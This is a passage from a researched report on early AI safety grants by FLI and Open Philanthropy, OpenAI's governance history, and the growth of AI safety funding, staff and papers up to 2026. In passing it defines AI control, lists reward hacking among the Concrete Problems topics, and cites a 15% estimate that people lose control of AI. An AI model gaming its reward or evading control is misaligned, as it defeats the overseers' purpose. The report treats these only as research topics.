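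The founders did drop the for-profit plan that month, mainly for another reason. According to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*, they had considered giving Musk a majority interest in the company and almost complete control. Sutskever and Greg Brockman, a third founder, told Musk that this could leave him in sole charge of an extremely powerful AI, even if he did not intend it. Musk ended the negotiations.

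When Musk left the board in February 2018, OpenAI announced that Karnofsky was one of only four remaining directors. Two months later, OpenAI published a charter. It promised that if another safety-conscious project came close to building AI that could outperform people at most economically valuable work, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and help it instead.

OpenAI created a for-profit company after all in March 2019. The first investors could earn at most 100 times their money, and the non-profit's board kept control. Directors with a financial stake could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Karnofsky, by then one of eight directors, had not stopped the change he was said to dislike, but he may have helped shape these safeguards. Moskovitz, unsure what could legally be made public, said only in general terms that Karnofsky had made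 room for concerns about safety and governance and encouraged the other leaders to spend time on them.

Karnofsky gave up the seat in 2021 because Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, had helped launch Anthropic, which gave him a direct conflict of interest. Open Philanthropy had disclosed the couple's relationship in 2017. Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy analyst whom he had endorsed, took his place.

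### The 2023 board crisis

In November 2023 Toner, Sutskever and two other directors dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. Most of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave, and within days Altman returned and Toner agreed to give up her seat.

Some of the background came out in Musk's lawsuit. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports Sutskever's testimony that he had been thinking about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year before Altman's dismissal. According to Dupré's *Under Threat of Perjury* (2026), Altman told Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board, when they had not. Asked under oath whether she believed Altman had been telling the truth, Murati said no.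 Musk's lawyers used testimony from Murati, Sutskever and Toner to attack Altman's credibility, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). The testimony therefore reached the public as part of one side's case, though it was sworn evidence from people who had worked closely with Altman.

This counts against the idea behind the grant. If the executive in charge of OpenAI's technology could not rely on what she heard about safety checks, a director who visited once a week would have had little chance of spotting the problem. When the board used its strongest legal power, it had to reverse its decision almost at once. A board seat gave one donor real influence in 2017, when OpenAI depended on donors, but by 2023 OpenAI depended on employees and investors who could take their work and money elsewhere.

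### The restructuring and Musk's lawsuit

OpenAI later planned to end the non-profit's control of the company, but dropped that plan in May 2025 after strong opposition. Under the restructuring it completed that October, the OpenAI Foundation controls the company and owns a large stake in it. OpenAI's lawyers valued the stake at roughly $200 billion, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had reviewed the change for a year and obtained commitments on governance. They had the authority to do this because OpenAI had begun as a charity. The non-profit structure that Karnofsky reportedly wanted to keep therefore did matter, though OpenAI had chosen it before he arrived.

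Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft of betraying the non-profit's mission. The case went to trial in Oakland in April 2026. On 18 May an advisory jury decided after two hours that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted its verdict. Musk said he would appeal. The jury answered only the questions about the deadline (The Decoder, 2026), so the verdict does not settle whether OpenAI betrayed its early donors. Musk was also poorly placed to argue their case, since he had sought control of a for-profit version himself.

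Christiano returned in September 2026, this time as a director of the OpenAI Foundation and a member of the committee that oversees safety and security across OpenAI. He explained his reasons in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), where he estimated a 15% risk that people would permanently and catastrophically lose control of AI within three years. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level, but he believed OpenAI could still reduce it significantly.

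## What became of the grantees and the field by 2026

At least four of the people who led the 24 computer science projects in FLI's 2015 round were still working on AI safety, or overseeing it, in 2025 or 2026: Paul Christiano, Stuart Russell, Owain Evans and Vincent Conitzer. The true number is probably higher, since nobody seems to have surveyed the grantees.

### Where the researchers went

The table covers 18 people, mainly grantees from 2015 to 2017 whose later careers are fairly easy to trace, plus some students from the groups they led. "Safety" means the person led a safety research group or published safety research in 2025 or 2026. "Oversight" and "advocacy" mean they worked on AI risk but no longer mainly as researchers. "Related" means they kept working on the technical problem in their grant, usually under a name such as robust machine learning, though the evidence for this is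 undated. "Other" means their main job in 2025 was something else. "Unclear" means only that there is no evidence from 2025 or later. Group sizes are estimates of full-time staff from a 2025 count of safety organisations.

| Person | Link to the grants | In 2025 or 2026 | Class and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell | FLI and Open Philanthropy | UC Berkeley | Safety: papers on assistance games |
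| Owain Evans | FLI, as a postdoc | Truthful AI | Safety: group of 3 |
| Vincent Conitzer | FLI | His own group, started in 2022 | Safety: group of 8 on multi-agent alignment |
| Yoshua Bengio | Open Philanthropy | LawZero, a non-profit he founded in 2025 | Safety: group of 10 |
| Anca Dragan | Open Philanthropy | UC Berkeley and Google DeepMind | Safety: 2025 paper on assistants that empower users |
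| Jacob Steinhardt | FLI, as a student | UC Berkeley | Safety: group of 9 |
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | Student on Russell's project | MIT | Safety: group of 10 |
| David Krueger | Student in Bengio's group | His own group, listed at Cambridge | Safety: group of 15 |
| Paul Christiano | FLI, as a student | OpenAI Foundation | Oversight: director and safety committee member |
| Nate Soares | Directed MIRI | MIRI | Advocacy: book calling for a halt to AI development |
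| Thomas Dietterich | FLI | Oregon State University | Related: detecting unfamiliar objects |
| Anqi Liu | Co-author on Brian Ziebart's project | Johns Hopkins University | Related: cautious prediction |
| Stefano Ermon | FLI, in 2015 and 2018 | Inception | Other: start-up that builds language models |
| Sergey Levine | Open Philanthropy | Physical Intelligence | Other: robotics company |
| Joelle Pineau | Open Philanthropy | Cohere | Other: company that sells language models |
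| Percy Liang | FLI and Open Philanthropy | – | Unclear: fellowship on AI assurance in 2022 |
| Brian Ziebart | FLI | – | Unclear: robust prediction until about 2018 |
| Benja Fallenstein | FLI, at MIRI | – | Unclear: MIRI's theory team left in 2024 |

Eight of the 18 count as "safety", but the table overrepresents people who stayed in the field, because someone who runs a safety group is much easier to find than someone who finished a doctorate and took a job in another field.

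The people who were students or postdocs at the time did very well. Evans, Steinhardt, Hadfield-Menell and Krueger now lead groups with about 37 staff between them. This is roughly what Daniel Dewey had in mind when he said a field needs professors who can take on students. However, there is no direct evidence that Open Philanthropy's money paid for Krueger's work.

The table leaves out 15 of FLI's 24 computer science leaders, many of whom were established in neighbouring fields before 2015. According to FLI, André Platzer's project contributed to a program for proving that systems such as self-driving cars obey their specifications. Manuela Veloso's robots learned to describe in words what they had done and why. Alex Aiken proposed to write algorithms for reasoning about probabilities and formally prove them correct. This work could make AI safer, but these researchers could return to their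 usual subjects without much change of direction when the grants ended, and most of them probably did.

### What happened to the institutions

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) closed on 16 April 2024. According to its closing website, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze its fundraising and hiring in 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. Ten years before it closed, FHI had found four people it wanted to hire but could afford only one. Money for this kind of work was much easier to find by 2020, but the freeze prevented FHI from raising it.

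The research group that grew out of the Oxford-Cambridge centre outlasted FHI. In 2018, FLI gave Allan Dafoe another $276,000 for the Governance of AI Program. His proposal, summarised in FLI's *2018 AGI Safety Grant Program*, covered Chinese AI research and policy, relations between governments and AI firms, ways to verify agreements about AI, and properties of AI systems that might affect how states govern them. To show that the subject mattered, it cited a survey, almost certainly the one Dafoe and Katja Grace had completed in 2016, in which the median AI researcher gave at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. The program later left Oxford, became the Centre for the Governance of AI, and had about 40 staff in 2025. Judged by the group's survival and size, FLI's $1.5 million grant to Nick Bostrom's centre looks like one of its better grants, even though the centre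 never produced the policies it had promised.

CHAI's five-year renewal, which Good Ventures dates to January 2021, should have run out around the start of 2026, and Russell's group has published new papers since then. The 2025 count listed ten full-time staff at CHAI. A CHAI researcher objected that this was far too low and said CHAI had about 18 technical staff.

AI Impacts has stayed small. Its FLI grant helped pay for one part-time researcher in 2015, and ten years later the organisation had about three people. MIRI turned mainly to advocacy.

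The Future of Life Institute (FLI) changed more than most of its grantees. It had no paid staff when it ran the first competition. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a computer programmer, made a large unconditional donation that now partly serves as an endowment. FLI spent about $17 million in 2024, according to its *Finances*, and 49% of that, more than $8 million, went to other organisations as grants. The whole 2015 round came to about $7 million. New and individual donors gave FLI only $85,000 in 2024, so it depends almost entirely on Buterin's money.

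FLI also moved away from grants for established professors. Since 2021 it has offered fellowships to PhD students and postdocs who study technical ways to prevent AI from causing an existential catastrophe. Its *Grantmaking work* also lists programs on nuclear war, AI governance in the US and China, and how AI could concentrate power.

### FLI's second round

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) held its second competition in 2018, this time for research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities about as broad as a person's. FLI's *2018 Annual Report* (2019) reports 181 applications and ten winners.

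| | 2015 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | about 300 | 181 |
| Money requested | $105 million | $47 million |
| Grants | 37 | 10 |
| Money recommended | $6.7 million | $2.0 million |
| Applicants who won | 12% | 5.5% |
| Average request | $350,000 | $260,000 |
| Average grant | $181,000 | $200,000 |
| Median grant | $125,000 | $222,000 |

Applicants were less than half as likely to win a grant as in 2015, but winners usually got more. The average grant was 77% of the average request, up from 52%. FLI had pressed applicants to cut their budgets in the first round, but seems to have done so much less, or not at all, later.

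Only Evans and Ermon led projects in both rounds. Evans used his second grant for his work on factored cognition, which means splitting hard questions into small steps. No AI at the time was good enough to test the idea properly, so people stood in for the AI. Ermon had worked on reliable reasoning under uncertainty in 2015, and used his second grant to study inverse reinforcement learning with several people or machines at once. This is harder than the one-person case because someone's behaviour may depend on what they expect the others to do.

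Dorsa Sadigh of Stanford also wanted to learn what people want, but she allowed for differences between them. One passenger may like a cautious self-driving car while another finds it annoying, and a system that averages their preferences may please neither. She proposed asking people to compare options and learning several sets of preferences from the answers. Peter Stone of the University of Texas wanted robots to learn morality from teammates, who would give negative feedback for actions they thought were wrong. Marcus Hutter of the Australian National University had developed a mathematical theory of an ideal general intelligence. He proposed extending it to agents that are part of the world they act on, which was also an aim of MIRI's 2015 project.

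The Anh Han of Teesside University used game theory to study which rewards and punishments would get competing AI developers to keep a safety agreement. The oddest project was James Miller's guide to utility functions, which economists use to describe what an agent wants. The guide was to discuss what extraterrestrial superintelligences might want, given that no one has observed any. Excluding Dafoe, Han and Miller, about 71% of the money went to computer science, compared with 57% in 2015.

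Conn (2018), in *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust*, confirms that both rounds were funded from Musk's original $10 million. The first was meant to use about $6 million and the second used $2 million, leaving about $2 million. It is unclear what happened to the rest, because FLI's overview of its grant programs doesn't connect any later program with the pledge. The overview also lists 34 grants in the 2015 round instead of 37. Perhaps three projects ended early or never started, which would also help explain why FLI's total for the round has fallen to $6.5 million.

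The second round mattered much less to the field than the first. In 2015, FLI's grants were nearly the only funding of their kind. By 2018, Open Philanthropy had given Bengio's institute in Montreal more than the second round's ten winners received in total.

### Funding from 2014 to 2026

No single data series covers the whole period. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* estimates what groups working on existential risk from AI spent each year until 2017, including on strategy, ethics and outreach. The third column below counts only the technical items in the underlying budgets. The figures from 2024 on are one funder's commitments, taken from Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*.

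| Year | Total | Technical research only | What the total counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million | about $1.0 million | Spending by the whole field |
| 2015 | $3.28 million | about $2.4 million | Spending by the whole field |
| 2016 | $6.56 million | about $4.7 million | Spending by the whole field |
| 2017 | $10.5 million (forecast) | about $5.7 million | Spending by the whole field |
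| 2024 | $168 million | – | One funder's commitments to technical safety, security and field-building |
| 2025 | $351 million | – | The same |
| 2026 | over $1 billion (expected) | – | The same |

The best totals for the years in between come from grant databases, and they fluctuate from year to year. Funders usually record a multi-year grant in the year they award it, so the full $12 million for CHAI counts toward 2021, although it was meant to last until about 2026.

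The change from spending to commitments also affects the comparison. For 2017, the budgets behind the first series include $450,000 for OpenAI's safety team, a guess at the cost of one or two people, but leave out the $10 million that Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI that year, which would have nearly doubled the total. Still, the growth since then is far too large to come from definitions alone, since one funder committed 16 times as much in 2024 as the whole field was expected to spend in 2017.

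Outsiders can easily get these totals wrong. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* puts Open Philanthropy's AI safety funding for 2024 at $63.6 million, which is 38% of the funder's own figure. The gap probably comes from unpublished grants and a narrower definition of safety.

The *AI safety funder bulletin* is meant to cover all the main philanthropic funders. Its figures for 2025 add up to roughly $550 million, with some double counting where one funder gives through another. About $400 million of that is Coefficient Giving's, including funding for work outside the categories in the table. The amounts expected for 2026 add up to about $1.8 billion. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, accounts for $350 million of that, and the OpenAI Foundation accounts for $250 million, which also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people. Both of these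 figures are guesses from partial information.

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy in 2016, now makes grants very differently. In 2016 it asked a dozen people to review MIRI's research before giving $500,000. In 2026 it approved $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman start an institute, 12 days after first speaking with him. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. In August 2026 Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to technical safety, security and field-building, slightly more than in all of 2025.

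The funder is hurrying because it thinks transformative AI may arrive within a few years, so a dollar spent now is worth more than one spent in two years. It also expects new donors to enter the field and wants organisations to be ready for their money. These are good reasons, but quick decisions checked by fewer people will also let through more bad grants. The funder says staff time is now the main limit on its work.

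Individual organisations have grown accordingly. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), the safety research non-profit FAR.AI announced more than $30 million in commitments for 2025 alone, more than four times what FLI gave its 37 projects.

### Governments and AI companies

The American government began funding technical AI safety research late and on a modest scale. The National Science Foundation awarded $10.9 million in 2023, less than a tenth of what Open Philanthropy committed the next year. Stuart Russell had guessed in 2014 that the agencies would wait for a technical framework and some results, and he was about right.

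Britain instead funded a government laboratory, announcing an initial £100 million in 2023 for the task force that became the AI Security Institute. The institute had an estimated 50 technical staff, the most of any employer in the 2025 count.

Estimates of what AI companies spend on safety are mostly guesswork. The estimate for 2017 was $2.1 million, including $1.5 million at DeepMind, and was based on informal conversations about who worked on what. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* also gives a later guess of $30 million a year. In the 2025 count, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had 85 technical safety researchers combined, so $30 million would be about $350,000 per researcher. That looks low for people who are expensive to hire and need a great deal of computing power. It is also hard to decide what counts as safety spending, since a method such as RLHF makes a model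 both safer and easier to sell.

The companies give away much less than they spend themselves. Their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, runs an AI Safety Fund of a little over $10 million, roughly the size of Musk's 2015 pledge. In one recent round, the fund chose from more than 100 proposals, according to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Some of the winning projects study whether AI agents could carry out cyberattacks or tasks that would enable large-scale harm.

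### How many people and papers

One author estimated that in September 2025 about 620 people were doing technical AI safety research at 68 organisations, and about 490 more worked on policy, forecasting and advocacy. In 2022 the same author's estimates were 300 and 100. At the start of 2014 MIRI had one full-time technical researcher.

These figures are in full-time equivalents, so two people who work half-time count as one. They cover organisations and research groups that focus on AI safety or contribute a lot to it. The compiler searched for these groups online and estimated their size from their websites, so the figures are rough. One organisation appears twice in the list, and a Cambridge institute that studies AI more broadly counts for 25 people, though someone who works there thought only about a quarter of its work was relevant. A bigger problem is that the list leaves people out,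 especially researchers in China and academics who work on safety without belonging to a safety group.

The supply of new people has grown considerably since FLI helped pay for a single workshop for 45 AI students. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* describes MATS, a training program that admits about 100 people a year, or 4–7% of applicants. MATS reports that more than 80% of its former participants work full-time in AI safety and security.

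The best figures on AI safety papers cover the three main machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. A language model classified every paper they accepted from 2019 on as being about AI safety or not, based on the title and abstract.

| Year | Safety's share | Papers on safety | All papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
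| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

Safety made up about one paper in 12 at these conferences in 2026. The count leaves out other conferences, workshops, preprints and essays, so safety's share of all AI research may differ. Some safety topics hardly appear at conferences. For example, only nine papers in eight years were about AI control, which means keeping a system from doing harm even if it is trying to.

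The definition is also narrower than FLI's in 2015. It covers misaligned and highly capable AI, while papers on reliability, truthfulness and explanation belong to a separate class. Much of the work that FLI paid for at Stanford, Oregon State and Illinois would probably fall into that class, so the count of nine papers for 2019 understates how much research of the kind FLI wanted was already under way.

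Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is the largest subject, with 657 of the 2,328 safety papers. Agent foundations, the theoretical work that both funders supported at MIRI, has 27. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers were linked to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, 150 of 954 were (about 16%). Even allowing for links that the search missed, most people who write safety papers now seem to work outside the organisations in the headcount, and the real number of researchers is probably well above 620.

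## How much of the later field the grants caused

Technical AI safety research had far more people, papers and money in 2026 than in 2015, but some of that growth would have happened without the first grants. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, use an imaginary grantee called Alice to show why a grant's effect is hard to measure. If ten other teams are working on her problem, they might well find her results without her, and counting her papers would then overstate what the grant achieved. Nobody can observe what would have happened without Alice's grant, so the evidence has to come from comparing grantees, checking dates and asking the people involved.

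### Comparing the grants

The table covers the main technical awards from both funders. It combines MIRI's two grants from Open Philanthropy in 2016 and 2017.

| Recipient | Chosen by | Amount | Kind of work | Background | By 2025 or 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell | Competition | $342,727 | Theory | Mainstream and safety | Others still build on assistance games |
| Liang | Competition | $255,160 | Machine learning | Mainstream | Problem active, first methods dated |
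| Fallenstein (MIRI) | Competition | $250,000 | Theory | Safety | Theory team left MIRI |
| Evans | Competition | $227,212 | Theory and experiments | Safety | Problem active, his solution less so |
| Dietterich | Competition | $200,000 | Machine learning | Mainstream | Problem active, first methods dated |
| Christiano | Competition | $50,000 | Theory | Safety | Companies use a similar idea |
| CHAI | Invitation | $5.6M | Both | Mainstream and safety | Still publishing |
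| MIRI | Invitation | $4.25M | Theory | Safety | Mainly advocacy |
| Bengio's institute | Invitation | $2.4M | Machine learning | Mainstream | Bengio runs a safety non-profit |
| Levine and Dragan | Invitation | $1.5M | Machine learning | Mainstream and safety | One in safety, one in robotics |
| Liang | Invitation | $1.3M | Machine learning | Mainstream | Unclear |
| OpenAI | Invitation | $30M | Machine learning | Mainstream and safety | Leading safety researchers had left |

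These cases can't show whether competitions or invitations work better. Every competition award in the table was below $350,000 and every invited award was above $1.3 million, so any difference in results could be due to the amount rather than the selection method.

Twelve cases is also a very small sample. Suppose that five of the six invited awards had led to lasting work, but only three of the six from the competition. Even that difference could be due to chance, because eight successes assigned at random would give the invited awards five or more 27% of the time. The sample favours people who are easy to trace, and it leaves out most of FLI's computer scientists.

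It seems fairly clear that problems lasted better than methods. Researchers still want systems that recognise unfamiliar inputs, but they can't easily apply the alarm thresholds and three-view error estimates of 2016 to a chatbot. Among the theories, assistance games lasted longest, probably because Russell's group described the problem in terms that machine learning researchers already used. Others could later try better algorithms on the same game. MIRI's theory was about idealised reasoners, and fewer people took it up. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, one author's database of events up to June 2026, lists almost no events for this kind of theory after 2021.

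Prior commitment also seems to have affected who stayed in the field. Evans, Christiano and Steinhardt were young and already interested in AI safety when FLI funded them, and all three still work on it or oversee it. Many of the established computer scientists probably went back to their usual subjects. This weakens the case for crediting the grants, because the people most likely to stay were also the most likely to have done the work anyway.

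The funders haven't settled on one way to choose grantees either. In 2025 Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* offered about $40 million in an open competition and encouraged people who had "barely thought about" the topics to apply. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, the same funder closed one of its open calls a year later so that staff could look for grantees themselves. It wanted to do both but didn't have enough staff.

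### Open Philanthropy's review of the FLI round

About a year and a half into the FLI grants, Open Philanthropy put many of them into rough groups.

| Open Philanthropy's opinion | Grants |
|---|---|
| Especially likely to help the field grow | 4 |
| Promising, and unlikely to have happened without the round | 9 |
| Policy and strategy, with at least some likely to have happened anyway | 6 |
| Effective altruism community, with similar work somewhat likely anyway | 8 |
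| CFAR and SPARC, likely to be valuable | 2 |
| In none of these groups | at least 8 |

The first five groups add up to 29, so the review leaves at least eight of the 37 projects unclassified. The unclassified number is higher if any groups overlap, which is possible because some of the policy projects came from people close to effective altruism.

Open Philanthropy described only nine of the 37 projects, about a quarter, as seemingly unlikely to have happened without the round. It did not say whether the same was true of the four it thought best for field growth. If all four also needed the money, the share rises to 13 of 37, or 35%, and the unclassified projects could push it higher. These estimates are loose because Daniel Dewey had little confidence in his judgements of the projects.

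Open Philanthropy thought its $1,186,000 had added relatively little to the papers and workshops, because the competition would have gone ahead without it. Howie Lempel, who handled the grant, believed that taking part had been worth the money but was less sure it had been worth his time.

A much better test would compare the applicants who narrowly missed funding with the weakest winners. About 38 people or teams submitted full proposals in 2015 and received no grant. Open Philanthropy worried that year that rejection might put talented applicants off the subject altogether. If the rejected applicants closest to the cut-off later did as much safety research as the weakest winners, the grants probably made little difference to who entered the field. But FLI kept the losing proposals confidential, and nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

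### Whether the money made the subject respectable

The case for the FLI round rests largely on its effect on academics. Open Philanthropy described it as the first set of grants openly meant for mainstream academic work on AI safety, and hoped it would make the subject seem more legitimate.

Opinion on AI safety changed in 2015, but most of the evidence is about the Future of Life Institute (FLI) conference in Puerto Rico. FLI's *2015* says that few AI researchers were thinking about safety beforehand, and that essentially everyone there had signed the open letter by the end. Open Philanthropy, whose staff attended, thought the conference led prominent people to take the issue more seriously. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) calls the conference a landmark. It took place before FLI had any of Musk's money to give away.

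The grants may have increased the letter's effect, because applying took more thought than signing. Some 300 applicants had to think about what safety research they would do. Open Philanthropy listed this among the round's likely benefits, and it would apply to rejected applicants as well as funded ones.

Still, the subject was slow to become respectable. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) calls AI safety a "nascent" field without a conference of its own, although by then the main AI conferences regularly held workshops on it. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, David Krueger says that most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe" until quite recently. The early grants contributed to the workshops, since grantees organised several of the first ones, but most of the profession remained unpersuaded.

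### Whether it launched later leaders

FLI funded an impressive list of people early, but Steinhardt, Evans and Christiano are weak evidence that the grants caused later work in the field, because all three were already interested in AI safety. A small grant could still have helped them by paying for time that a university would not. Dietterich is a better example of the grants' effect, because his project seems to have been new.

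Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) describes successes from ten years of grants, including Redwood Research, which works on AI control, and the training programme MATS. The only success it lists from an early technical grantee is Percy Liang's Cybench, a much later test of whether models can carry out cyberattacks. The article was meant to attract donors, which favoured recent work, but its choice of examples still suggests that the funder may not count its first university grants among its clearest successes.

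### The links to NSF and DARPA

Open Philanthropy thought the round might also have influenced two American science agencies, and here the dates allow a closer check.

On 28 August 2015, NSF's *Dear Colleague Letter* (2015) invited proposals on intelligent systems that monitor and assess themselves, measuring their own uncertainty, diagnosing their own faults and changing their behaviour when something is going wrong. Open Philanthropy understood that Hector Munoz-Avila, a program director at the NSF, had contacted Stuart Russell partly because of FLI's open letter, and that Russell had argued for wording similar to FLI's call for proposals. The NSF letter lists Munoz-Avila as one of its two contacts, which fits this account.

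FLI probably did affect what the NSF asked for, but through the open letter and Russell's reputation rather than the research it funded. The NSF published its letter four days before FLI's grants began, so that research can't have prompted it. The NSF's letter created no new programme or separate budget, and proposals had to compete with everything else in an existing programme, so at most it moved some money towards these topics.

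The link to DARPA is much weaker. Open Philanthropy thought DARPA's explainable AI programme might be related to the interest and press around FLI's round, but said it had no specific information about a causal connection. *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021) says the agency formulated the programme in 2015. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016) presented it to possible applicants in August 2016, and research started in May 2017. The order of events therefore allows for some influence.

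But DARPA had good reasons of its own to fund research on explainable AI. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha describe an intelligence analyst who has to decide whether to believe a recommendation from software, and an operator who has to know when to rely on an autonomous vehicle. The most accurate methods, such as deep learning, were often the hardest to explain. A military agency that planned to use these methods would have wanted explanations even without an open letter about AI risk. Without better evidence, this program shouldn't count as a result of the grants.

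### Other explanations for the growth

The timing of the field's growth suggests that progress in AI was the main cause. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* counts 351 safety papers on a large preprint server in 2021 and 427 in 2022, an increase of 22%. The count then rose to 890 in 2023, 2,191 in 2024 and 3,813 in 2025. This rapid growth began just after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and six or seven years after the first grants. The counts come from a keyword search, which misses some papers and includes others by mistake, but these errors are unlikely to explain a ninefold rise in three years.

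A delay of this length would be expected even if the grants caused much of the later field, because a student who started a doctorate in 2016 might finish in 2021 and have students of her own by 2024. The dates therefore fit both explanations, and the papers' authorship is better evidence. Only about 16% of the safety papers counted at two leading conferences in 2026 had a known link to a safety organisation or funder. Former grantees and their students can't account for most of the rest, though many of the newcomers took up questions that the earlier researchers had defined.

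Some subjects also grew with very little grant money. In the *Genealogy* database, papers on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a network computes its answers, rose from 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025, while recorded grants for the subject came to only about $1 million. That figure is surely too low, because it leaves out general grants that paid partly for interpretability. It also leaves out research inside companies, but that research is one of the rival explanations for the growth.

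Companies had long been interested in the subject. According to Campos and Schiff, MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, who became the company's first investor. DeepMind therefore had links to people worried about AI risk years before FLI existed. Christiano and Dario Amodei were at the dinner that led to OpenAI's founding. Open Philanthropy's $30 million came later and may have helped OpenAI's safety team grow, but the team did not depend on it to exist.

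*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the 2016 paper by Amodei, Christiano and others, is another candidate. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) credits it with turning philosophical worries into a technical agenda of five problems:

- side effects, such as a robot that knocks over a vase because nobody told it not to
- reward hacking, or scoring well in a way that defeats the purpose
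- scalable oversight, when people can check only a little of what a system does
- safe exploration, or learning by trial and error without disastrous errors
- distributional shift, when new conditions differ from those in training

Campos and Schiff also consider the paper one of the main influences that brought AI safety into mainstream academia. A free paper that many researchers could use may well have done more than a few dozen grants. But the two explanations overlap, because several of the paper's authors had held FLI grants, reviewed proposals for FLI or advised Open Philanthropy. The early funders and the paper drew on the same small group of people, so it is hard to divide the credit between them.

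Public attention after ChatGPT also brought in governments. Campos and Schiff describe a rush of new talent and a shift by donors towards policy, while companies with enormous budgets drew the best-equipped research out of universities. Without the early grants, some ministers would still have wanted experts to test models like ChatGPT, but they might have had fewer experts to hire and fewer tests ready to use. Coefficient Giving says that Britain's AI Security Institute now also does the kind of research Redwood began.

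On this evidence, the first grants probably affected which people and ideas were ready in 2022 more than they affected how large the field became afterwards. They may have brought some of the work forward by a few years. Some kind of field would almost certainly exist in 2026 without them, because companies selling systems that sometimes misbehaved needed people to work out why.

### Existing research under a new label

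Open Philanthropy's worry about relabelled research can mean either that the work isn't safety research or that the grant changed nothing.

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss a simple definition that helps with the first complaint. On this definition, a project is AI safety research if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They point out that many people in the field don't talk this way, but under the definition Brian Ziebart's cautious predictors, for instance, could be safety research even though he started work on them before the competition. The second complaint would still apply to his grant, and it is more serious for a funder whose purpose is to build a field.

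But a familiar topic doesn't always mean that a grant was wasted. Liang's first project was close to ordinary machine learning, and a strict reviewer might have rejected it for that. He went on to build one of the tests that Coefficient Giving is proudest of. Reviewers can't tell an applicant's motives from a proposal, but ten years later they can see who kept working on the subject after the money ran out. By that standard, the charge is fair for some of FLI's grants and wrong for others, and nobody has checked enough of them to say which is more common.

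### Dependence on one funder

FLI's first round had two donors, but by the early 2020s the field relied heavily on one, Open Philanthropy, which had given about $330 million by 2023, according to Campos and Schiff. They say it is "difficult to overstate the importance" of this money. They also note that the money let Open Philanthropy promote its own strategy and beliefs through many channels. A mistake by such a funder can affect the whole field.

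Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has admitted that it was slow to act on its view that better AI models were making technical safety work more valuable. It said it was glad that a smaller fund had been paying for some of that work in the meantime. Favaloro, who makes technical grants there, acknowledged in an online discussion that a shortage of grantmakers had limited this funding. He added that when his team looked for opportunities it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to start.

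Much of the problem probably remains. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* argues that it has largely passed because government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. But the government programmes in the database total about $339 million over several years, while Coefficient Giving committed $351 million to technical safety, security and field-building in 2025 alone. The database leaves out most of that $351 million because it relies on published grants.

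The *AI safety funder bulletin* has better signs of change. Coefficient Giving's $400 million was roughly 73% of the giving the bulletin lists for 2025, and its expected $1 billion would be about 56% of the total for 2026. Coefficient Giving says that in 2025 it directed more than $200 million, across all its causes, from donors other than Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna.

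Having more donors would protect grantees if Good Ventures lost interest in AI or refused to fund a particular kind of group. It would protect less against bad judgement if the donors all took the same advice, and Coefficient Giving's staff advise more than 20 of the individual donors now giving to AI safety. Donors who disagree with those staff would protect better against bad judgement.

### A narrow community

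In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) describe the field as a single community with shared values and its own ways of deciding what is true. They studied its web forums, career advice, forecasts, research papers and prize competitions, and argue that these reinforce one another. A student might read *Superintelligence*, join a forum, get career advice there and take a job at an AI company, all without leaving the community.

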